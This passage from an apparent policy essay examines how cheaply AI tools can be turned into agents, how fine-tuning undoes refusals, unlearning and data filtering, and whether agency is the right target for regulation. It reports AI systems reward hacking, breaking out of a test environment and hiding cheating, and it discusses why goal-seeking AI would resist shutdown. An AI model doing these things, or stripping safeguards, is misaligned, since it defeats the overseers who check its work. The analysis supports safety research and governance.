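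| GLM-4.7-Flash without the training | – | – | 0.384 | – |

(API cost is what the builder's own model cost to run, not including GPUs. Codex is OpenAI's coding scaffold.)

Opus 5.5's scaffold narrowly beat Claude Code. Its entire lead came from fixing one more bug, worth 0.067, and it did slightly worse at writing GPU programs. The result at the bottom of the table may be more informative, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced, for 14 cents, a scaffold that scored about 65% as high as Claude Code.

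The scores also depended heavily on the model inside the scaffold. GPT-6.1 Sol's scaffold scored 0.435 with one model and 0.072 with another, mainly because it accepted the second model's false claims to have finished. A quickly built scaffold can therefore work well with the model its author designed it for but fail badly with a different one.

The three proprietary models matched the expert recipe for training, with score differences too small to distinguish from chance. This took 48 GPU-hours, and the AI's own work cost between $11 and $85. None of the eight runs by open-weight models improved GLM-4.7-Flash by more than the evaluation noise, and one made it much worse. So the engineering is still difficult, though a few leading models can do it overnight.

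As with LIMI, the starting model was not a tool, since GLM-4.7-Flash already solved 38% of the tasks before the twelve hours began. The builders were also agents, of the kind that a strict tool-only regime would forbid. If such a regime worked from the start, nobody could use Opus 5.5 for the engineering, and conversion would need skilled people again. If the regime came after powerful agents had spread, anyone who kept a copy might still be able to use it for this work.

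### What a leading agent costs

The companies with the best agents spend far more than any of these experiments did. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a single practice task costs $200 to $2,000, though a few cost as much as $20,000. A copy of a website for agents to practise on might cost about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

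The developer then has to run the tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that large developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. Zhou and colleagues' experiment used 48 GPU-hours for 655 tasks, or about 4.4 GPU-minutes per task. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, which is a high price, that is 73 cents per task, so Mechanize's estimate is more than 3,000 times as high.

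Environments are still a small part of the total cost. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion, roughly double the figure for 2025. That covers all of its research, and there is no public figure for agents alone. But spending on that scale gives some idea of why a $900 training run does not produce a competitor to OpenAI's models.

Besides money, another obstacle is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about this most. For example, a coding agent might look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Designing graders that resist such tricks takes many rounds of correction, and several interviewees said that maintaining quality was the main obstacle to producing more tasks. Someone who copied the training algorithm would still need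 to build the environments, which is harder.

Developers have also started agent training much earlier in a model's training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) lists several leading coding models that have a mid-training stage with agentic data. This stage is often hundreds of billions of tokens long. One of the models, GLM-5, had about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, equivalent to almost 7% of all the tokens in GLM-4.5's training. That is well above the 1% that Davidson and colleagues found typical for fine-tuning in 2023. The practice has also spread to small models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on a user's own device, whose second mid-training phase includes recordings of agents and tool use.

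This makes the usual boundary between training a model and converting it hard to find. A company could take the scaffold off one of these models, sell it as a chatbot and call it a tool. Anyone who obtained the weights would need only the six-line loop to get a fairly good agent, because the company had already paid for the rest. For such a model, the conversion time is an afternoon at most. (It could be longer if the company had also trained in limits on acting, since the user would have to undo them.)

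### Starting without agent data

A fairer test of a tool-only regime would start with a model whose developers had left out agent data. Singhal and colleagues at Nvidia came close to this while studying whether mid-training made their models better agents. For comparison, they needed models that went straight from pretraining to fine-tuning, and they report that Nvidia's pretraining data contained almost no agent interactions.

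One comparison used an early version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The team fine-tuned it on a mixture of data that focused on agent work. After 33 billion tokens, it fixed 57.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and after 100 billion it fixed 59.7%. GLM-4.5, a model more than ten times the size and among the best open-weight agents of mid-2025, had scored 64.2%. (The scaffolds may have differed, so the gap is approximate.)

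A standard rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the cost. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token:

6 × 3 billion × 33 billion ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for one of the GPUs in the Meta experiment, this would take about 400 GPU-hours. The longer version would take about 1,250. The real totals are probably higher, because agent recordings are long and models of this type are hard to run efficiently. Even several times as much would be cheap for a company, and many universities could afford it.

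In tokens, though, Nemotron's fine-tuning was about 10,000 times as large as LIMI's, with 33 billion tokens against the number in LIMI's 78 examples. If Nemotron's pretraining was roughly as long as GLM-4.5's, the fine-tuning added between 0.14% and 0.43% to it. That is still under 1%, which is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' old estimate. LIMI's figure of one seven-millionth looks far too low for a model that starts with almost no agent training.

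The mid-training experiments also suggest that agent recordings were the more useful part of the data. A further 100 billion tokens of mid-training on software projects, without any agent recordings, raised the final score by less than one point. When recordings made up 10% of the same amount of training, the score rose by 3.8 points. The recordings came from more than ten scaffolds, because those from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others. They totaled about 39 billion tokens, from over a million attempts at tasks. Some of these attempts came from earlier models that served as teachers, so Nvidia's method, like LIMI's, relied on existing agents.

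A competent coding agent is therefore cheap to make from a model with little agent training, as long as recordings are available. There is much less evidence on turning such a model into a leading agent. After fine-tuning alone, Nvidia's larger model fixed 72.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but solved only 11.7% of DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of long programming tasks. Another 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised its DeepSWE score by 4 points, to 15.7%, and its SWE-bench Verified score by only 1.4 points. Mid-training, the expensive part of agent training, seems to matter more as tasks get longer.

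The difference between an adequate agent and a leading one matters in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.25 times the human-built references across all six jobs, while the open-weight agents averaged 0.53 times. The weaker agents also had plenty of agent training and could operate a computer for hours, but they could not reliably build the next agent. Some of the gap may come from better pretraining, since the benchmark does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of agent training.

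No experiment has yet made that separation. It would require a model as strong as the current leaders, trained without agent recordings, tool use or practice environments. Researchers would then convert copies of it into agents with increasing budgets, perhaps from 1,000 GPU-hours to several million, and compare each copy with an equally large model that had received agent training throughout. One set of copies could learn from existing recordings, while another would have to generate its own. Leading developers have a commercial reason not to train such a model, and Nvidia's small one is only a partial substitute.

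If the strong model caught up after a few thousand GPU-hours, leaving agent data out of training would give a regime very little time. If catching up took millions of GPU-hours and hundreds of thousands of practice tasks, a conversion would be large enough that regulators would have some chance of noticing it. A tool-only regime would then also need to control the recordings and environments, but many of the recordings are already public.

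## Fine-tuning that undoes limits built into released models

A developer who leaves agent recordings out of training can also try to build a limit into the weights, such as the stunted ability to plan that Aguirre suggests. Once the model is released, further training can reverse that limit. One way to limit a model is refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests that it could fulfil. Another is unlearning, which tries to erase a capability from a finished model. A third is data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training starts so that the model never acquires the capability. Nearly all the experiments on how long these limits last test knowledge, mostly of biology and medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about agency.

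### Refusals

A model that refuses to explain something usually still has the explanation in its weights, so it takes very little further training to get the model to answer. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few examples could weaken a model's refusals. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards last by training a model against simulated fine-tuning, but other researchers found that this method held up poorly against their attacks.

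*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, because some attacks produced models that complied with everything but were probably too damaged to be very useful. Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 for compliance after at least one attack.

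Hossain and colleagues also note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. Each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. A tool that had merely learned to decline to run commands would probably be about as easy to convert into an agent, although none of these tests measured that.

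### Unlearning

Unlearning is supposed to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. RMU, a method researchers often use for comparison, scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve it on everything else. A model treated this way can do very badly on the subject at first, then recover quickly when fine-tuned.

One possible explanation for why fine-tuning can undo unlearning is that the knowledge was still in the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after unlearning and found hardly any change in the first two-thirds of the layers. Most of the change was near the output, where the model converts its internal representations into words.

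A 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger gives more direct evidence. According to *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), they retrained models on some of the removed facts and checked whether others came back. Because the retraining data did not contain those other facts, any that returned must have still been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a recovery of more than 88%, and adds that even fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

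Newer methods do better, at least against light retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the unlearning algorithm updates the weights. When the researchers retrained their models on a tenth of the removed material, the models recovered less of it if they had been unlearned with the new updates, whichever unlearning method was used. The best combination of method and update stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. However, a determined user could retrain on more than a tenth of it.

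### Deep Ignorance

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they filtered out documents on biology related to biological weapons, using this relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

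The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and let about half of them back in. Every version of the filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

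On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

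The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the relevant science. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the unlearning method that was the main alternative.

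This is a large improvement on unlearning, but the retraining was still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs around $50 and takes about 10 GPU-hours, roughly 0.06% of the approximately 15,600 GPU-hours used to train each model originally.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect that getting the right text would be harder. The collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. If they are right, the filter protects mainly against people who do not already have good data.

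Filtering also gives little protection when someone supplies the model with the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available and gives the same warning about information the model gets through search or other tools.

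### Results since then

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computation only about 30-fold. Retraining the filtered model to normal performance took 13 times as many tokens as retraining a model that had undergone unlearning.

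*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to push the model away from medicine. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The last column compares this number with the roughly 20.6 billion tokens used to pretrain the larger model.

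| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights | Share of pretraining (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | 0.0011% |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.010% |

At the larger size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, and its advantage grew with every increase in scale. The amount of retraining is still tiny, since by the rule of thumb used for Nemotron, one GPU could process 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

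These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, probably in part because the tests differ. Deep Ignorance tested knowledge of facts, and a model can get better at predicting the wording of medical papers without learning many facts. The models in the table were also much smaller.

It is unclear whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in models that predict protein sequences and were trained without viral proteins. Restoring the smallest models cost almost nothing, while the largest, with 3 billion weights, took $47 to $79 of computing time. The team trained only one model of each kind at each size, and the relevant sequences were already public. A cost that rises with size could become an obstacle, but nobody has tested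 this on a model near the current leaders.

The most serious challenge is to the Deep Ignorance result itself. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the original models and found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse after inexpensive changes that did not alter the models' answers. They also gave a simple mathematical example of a model that contained no information about its target and still learned it in a single step, so a model's ignorance at release does not guarantee that it will learn slowly afterwards.

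Their runs were short, at 293 steps with three repetitions, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000 steps. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still finished slightly behind the unfiltered one, at 54% compared with 60%. But the result does mean that the 10,000-step figure applies only to the attacks one team tried, and a better attack might need far fewer steps. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who include two leaders of the Deep Ignorance project, say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this onerous.

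### Could a developer filter out agency?

Filtering training text has worked best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of it, and has done much less to prevent general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was more easily swayed by a few examples in the prompt. They suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn a scientific fact but can pick up a way of responding from almost any text.

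Agency is a skill, rather than a body of facts or a manner of responding. Casper and colleagues list skills whose good and bad uses are closely entangled, such as attacking and defending computer systems, as an open problem for filtering. No published experiment has tried to filter agency out of a language model's pretraining text. The following discussion of whether this could work is conjecture, though evidence supports some of its steps.

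Human writing is full of examples of agency. Repair manuals, detective novels and council minutes all describe people choosing an action, seeing what happens and choosing again. Deep Ignorance could start its filter from a list of technical terms that rarely appear outside biology. An equivalent list for agency is hard to imagine, and a filter that caught most of the relevant passages might leave little text worth training on.

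Rathi and Radford worry that sufficiently large models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that a filter misses. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from snippets quoted in English documents. Any realistic filter for agency would miss far more than a few examples.

Suppressing agency would also damage the model as a tool. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its error on biology questions rose almost four times as much as on general ones, because biology is closely related to medicine. Planning is the ability closest to agency, and even Karnofsky's tool has to work out the best action, so a model that could not plan would be a poor tool as well as a poor agent. If it could still plan, a scaffold could turn it into an agent by carrying out its plans.

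The open-book result, which tested facts, suggests that a model can get what it lacks from outside. This applies only partly to agency. A scaffold can supply the loop and even examples of how an agent works, but Qwen3-8B's poor results suggest that it cannot supply much competence, at least to a small model.

Recordings of agents at work are a more promising target for filtering than agency in general, because they have a distinctive format and developers can leave them out, as Nvidia largely did in pretraining. The fine-tuning that then produced a competent coding agent used 33 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as the attack on Deep Ignorance. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia was not looking for the minimum, but it suggests that withholding agent recordings might force attackers to do more retraining than withholding a branch of biology. However, anyone can download agent recordings,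 whereas the biology data were expensive to assemble.

Selective filtering within those recordings looks less promising. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on about 1,000 artificial recordings, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When every harmful action was deleted from the recordings, the rate still rose to 24.6%. Recordings that were harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%. The test used one model and a single prompt for each scenario, and it measured a disposition to misbehave, not the ability to act. Still, it shows that a trait can remain in the data after its visible instances are deleted.

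Rathi and Radford hypothesise that filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI could weaken a model's ability to scheme against them. This ability is a narrower target than agency because it depends on specific knowledge, but filtering is untested against both.

Developers could also let a model learn to act, but in a part they can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model during pretraining and steered what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language into separate modules. Deleting a module removed most of the corresponding capability. The remaining model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data, but the test used only about half a million tokens, and the team expects a larger retraining effort to recover some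 of the lost capability. They tested models of up to 5 billion weights.

The method also worked much better than filtering when the team had labelled only part of the data, and anyone trying to isolate agency would have only partial labels too. A developer could send all agent recordings to one module and delete that module before release. The rest of the model would still have been trained on the manuals, novels and minutes, and nobody has tested how much agency it would have learned from them.

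## Whether agency is what corresponds to the bomb

Breakout time has a clear end point because the treaty forbids a specific thing, a nuclear explosive device. Governments argue about how long a country would need to build one, but hardly ever about what counts as one. A similar measure for AI also needs an end point, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. The six-line loop turned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, into an agent that fixed one software bug in twenty. That conversion was complete in an afternoon if the forbidden thing is agency itself, but it had hardly begun if the forbidden thing is an agent that outperforms experts at most kinds of work.

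### Four candidates

The simplest candidate is agency itself. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) call agency a risk at any level and propose measuring it separately from intelligence and setting legal ceilings on it. The argument for drawing the line at agency is that when a system only answers questions, a person has to act on the answers, and that person can hesitate, ask a colleague or get caught.

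Aguirre's candidate for the counterpart to the bomb is a system that combines agency, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car acts by itself and AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but neither could plausibly escape human control, because each can do only one thing. On this view, the danger comes from a system that can pursue a goal across many fields and outthink the people who try to stop it. Prohibiting only systems that combine all three properties would also leave most useful products legal, which makes the rule easier to defend politically.

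Others worry about dangerous capability, whoever acts on it. If an AI system helps to design a disease, the harm to victims is the same even if a person carries out the instructions. AI companies come closest to holding this position. The safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI first published in 2023 treat autonomy as one dangerous ability among several. They call for stronger safeguards once a model can, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Deep Ignorance addresses the same worry by filtering biology out of a model's training text. But the frameworks call for safeguards rather than a ban, so even the companies do not quite treat capability as equivalent to a bomb.

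The last candidate is superintelligence in any form. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That description applies whether or not the system acts by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also draw the line at superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for ignoring agency is that an adviser far cleverer than its users might not need any powers of its own, since it could get things done by persuading people. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* interprets the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. Such a ban would take effect before a superintelligent system existed,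 and somebody would have to estimate the chance that a given action would produce one.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the superintelligence statement and is also the best-known advocate of building AI without agency.

### The case for a machine without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and for a sufficiently capable model, the surest way to a high score could be to take control of the scoring and stop anyone from taking it back. A model pretrained to imitate people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. And a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

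Bengio and colleagues break agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only learns to estimate the probability of each result has no such preference. They claim that a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk.

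Their "agency" includes intelligence as one of its three parts, so it is closer to Aguirre's combination than to the bare ability to act. They also think narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe enough. They most want to remove the goals, and their proposed "Scientist AI" is an attempt to keep general intelligence without goals.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over the theories. The system treats text as evidence about the person who wrote it. If the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that somebody wrote this and estimates separately whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns only to continue the text, so it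 may reproduce people's lies and ambitions along with their knowledge.

For any well-posed question, the data and the starting assumptions determine a single correct probability. A perfectly trained system would therefore have no freedom to slant its answers to bring about an outcome. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. A theory that included a hidden goal would take longer to describe, and every ten extra bits of description divide a theory's starting probability by 1,024. Real training only approximates this ideal, so these are reasons to expect honest answers, but they don't guarantee them.

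Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to make the argument mathematical. Their central rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing a forecast of the next step makes that step more likely. An agent that wanted the number to reach 10 would forecast "right" whenever it was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. A predictor with no stake in the result has to treat left and right as mirror images, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. The predictor could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple example.

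Their main result limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

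Those numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is modest because nothing in the training favours such answers. If some ordinary feature of training did favour dangerous predictors, C could be large and the limit would be useless. They also give only a list of requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, so a developer would still have to work out how to do it.

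The result covers hidden goals inside one predictor, but not deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or groups of interacting predictors. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could turn the system into an agent, even inadvertently, with something like Tallinn's "master" program. If the design works, it keeps a tool from developing goals by itself, but a person can still give it goals.

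### Whether tools would stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that economic pressure will push people from tools to agents. A person who checks every step slows the work. If checking takes half of the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, and if checking takes a tenth, the limit is ten times. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Human checking may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided who won.

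Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because acting is a way to learn. A system that can choose its own data or stop an experiment early will learn more from the same resources. The best agent must also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions.

As Gwern notes, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also concerns performance, not safety. Tools can get some of the learning advantage too. The 2025 Scientist AI design would favour experiments likely to remove the most uncertainty, and people would run them. In the 2026 version, ordinary program code could run searches and use other software, as long as any trained component that chose these steps was optimised only for better predictions. Neither paper shows its design working at the scale of the leading models.

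The commercial argument is harder to answer with engineering. Bengio and colleagues say that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, describes even agentic extensions of the predictor as part of LawZero's current research. Governments negotiated the non-proliferation treaty because they expected many states to want the bomb. Strong demand for agents is a good reason to expect violations of a ban on them, but it does not show that the ban draws the line in the wrong place.

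Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that when someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. His argument does not depend on the market. The resources available for the plan include the tool itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan becomes. A less explicit plan might have people copy the software into another system, or lead them to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

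In the comments, one reader replied that a tool does what someone asks and then stops, as Google Maps gives directions to Tunbridge Wells without adding a route to Timbuktu. The response was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still turn the tool into an agent. That is correct, but a person would have to carry out the plan. In a country that forbids agents, doing so would also break the law, and a tool that took its user's real constraints into account should rank the plan lower.

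The Scientist AI proposal concedes part of Armstrong's worry, that asking the system for plans of action could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking. One remedy is to ask about an imagined world in which someone deletes the answer before anyone can read it, so that manipulating the reader would achieve nothing. Armstrong's argument therefore gives little reason to think that a tool will turn itself into an agent, but good reason to expect clever tools to keep recommending that change to their users.

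Yudkowsky and Soares think the trouble starts earlier, during training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so they can't make them docile just by wanting to. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Two of its examples are OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

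Bengio's side can accept all of this, since it is why they want to change how models are trained. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained both models to get results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated while working as a coding agent. The examples are good evidence that rewarding results produces something like drive, but much weaker evidence that learning to predict would do the same. Prediction is not entirely safe either. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play an agent.

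It is also unclear whether Bengio's protections would hold for a system far more capable than people. On the forum LessWrong, one critic of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* found the direction promising but thought that the paper separated agents from non-agents too sharply, and expected basically all of its protections to fail at superhuman ability. People who share that expectation have a reason to prefer a ban on superintelligence in any form.

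### Measuring agency

If agency comes in degrees, a regime that limits it needs a way to measure it. Boddy and Joseph suggest measuring how rigidly a system keeps the same preferences from task to task, how far it can proceed without asking a person, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. Existing tests mostly record whether agents complete tasks, which mixes up agency with intelligence.

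They would take the measurements inside the model. A probe, which is a simple statistical test, would look for a pattern in the network's internal activity that goes with persistence, for example. Adding more of that pattern while the model runs should make it more persistent, and subtracting it should make it less so:

new internal state = old internal state + (setting × pattern)

Boddy and Joseph call this control an "agency slider". Earlier researchers had used the same technique to read and change a chatbot's estimates of user traits such as age or education. Nobody had tried it on agency when Boddy and Joseph made their proposal.

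Boddy and Joseph compare a legal ceiling on agency to the thresholds for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a kilogram is the same amount in every country, but a persistence score might not mean the same thing in two different models. Careful calibration could help. A high score is also not always bad, since Boddy and Joseph would want an agent that runs critical infrastructure to be persistent, because that makes it reliable. The slider that measures and lowers a model's agency can also raise it, so anyone who had the weights could use it to turn a tool into an agent.

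Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, instead measure how an organisation uses a system, on two five-level scales. The autonomy scale runs from a person who commands every step to one who only watches. They define agency as what the system can perceive and affect, and that scale starts with a model that can only work on the text supplied to it. Systems in the middle can read outside sources but not change them, and those at the top make payments or alter official records, where mistakes are hard to undo.

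An inspector could check much of this by examining the program and its permissions, but the scores would apply only to one use of the model. The same weights could be at the bottom of both scales in one office and at the top in another, and new permissions could move them from bottom to top in minutes. The scales therefore work well for rules about use but poorly for rules about what people may possess.

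### Four hard cases

Each candidate gives a sensible answer for an ordinary chatbot or a runaway superintelligence. They differ more on awkward cases.

| System | Agency itself | Agency, generality and intelligence | Dangerous capability | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whose every suggestion a person approves unread | Permitted on paper, forbidden in substance | The same, if it is general and highly capable | Depends on what it can do | Forbidden only if superintelligent |
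| Predictor that designs a pathogen | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden only if superintelligent |
| Weak agent that books travel | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A thousand narrow tools joined by one program | Forbidden if the program acts by itself | Forbidden if the whole is also general and highly capable | Depends on what the whole can do | Forbidden if the whole is superintelligent |

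The adviser is technically a tool under most definitions, because a person makes every decision. But a clerk who approves 2,000 suggestions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and may well stop reading them. Safin and Balta define five levels of autonomy, in which the human is an "approver" at the fourth and an "observer" at the fifth. A clerk who never reads anything does less than the observer, who is supposed to watch for mistakes. Gwern describes a similar drift in American drone warfare, where operational pressure was slowly leading human controllers to give approval without real review. This adviser would satisfy a rule that only requires somebody to click "approve", but not Aguirre's demand for "meaningful" human control. To enforce that demand, a regulator would have to find out whether people were reading what they approved.

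A safer arrangement is what Safin and Balta call a "supertool", which can do powerful and often irreversible things, but only when a person explicitly triggers each step. The person does more than approve a finished suggestion, but may still trigger steps without thinking.

The predictor is the best argument for treating dangerous capability as what corresponds to the bomb. It has no goals and only answers questions, yet a person could use a bioweapon design from one of its answers to cause an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues list designing bioweapons among the possible misuses of their own system. They propose having a second copy estimate the probability that an answer will cause harm, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. That could work for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, but someone with a copy of the weights could leave out the check.

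The travel agent is evidence against treating agency as the equivalent of the bomb. It acts by itself, so a ban on agency would forbid it, although the worst it is likely to do is book the wrong flight. If it can pay without asking, it even reaches the top of both of Safin and Balta's scales, which makes it what they call a "transformative agent". The scales measure how far a system can reach and how closely people supervise it, but not how clever it is. A regime based on agency would need an exemption for weak systems, which would make it much like Aguirre's.

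With the thousand tools, it is hard to decide what counts as one system. Each tool is narrow and harmless by itself. A program that chooses among them, runs them and passes results from one to the next could be general, capable and autonomous even though no single part is all three. The whole system matters, as it does with centrifuges in a cascade, so an AI regulator would have to examine the complete working system rather than approve its models one at a time. Bengio and colleagues have not shown that their safety result for one predictor would hold for several interacting predictors.

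Aguirre's combination handles these cases best, if regulators apply it to whole systems and to how people use them. It permits the travel agent, and it can catch the adviser and the joined tools when they are powerful enough to be dangerous. It fails on the pathogen, which needs a separate rule about capability. Agency by itself is a poor equivalent of the bomb, because a weak and harmless system can have it and a dangerous system can lack it.

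### How an agent differs from a bomb

Even the combination is an imperfect match for the bomb, because bombs have almost no everyday use. The 1968 treaty did provide for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for excavation, but they never became a normal business. Agents, by contrast, write software, answer customers' questions and arrange travel, and companies already sell them to millions of people.

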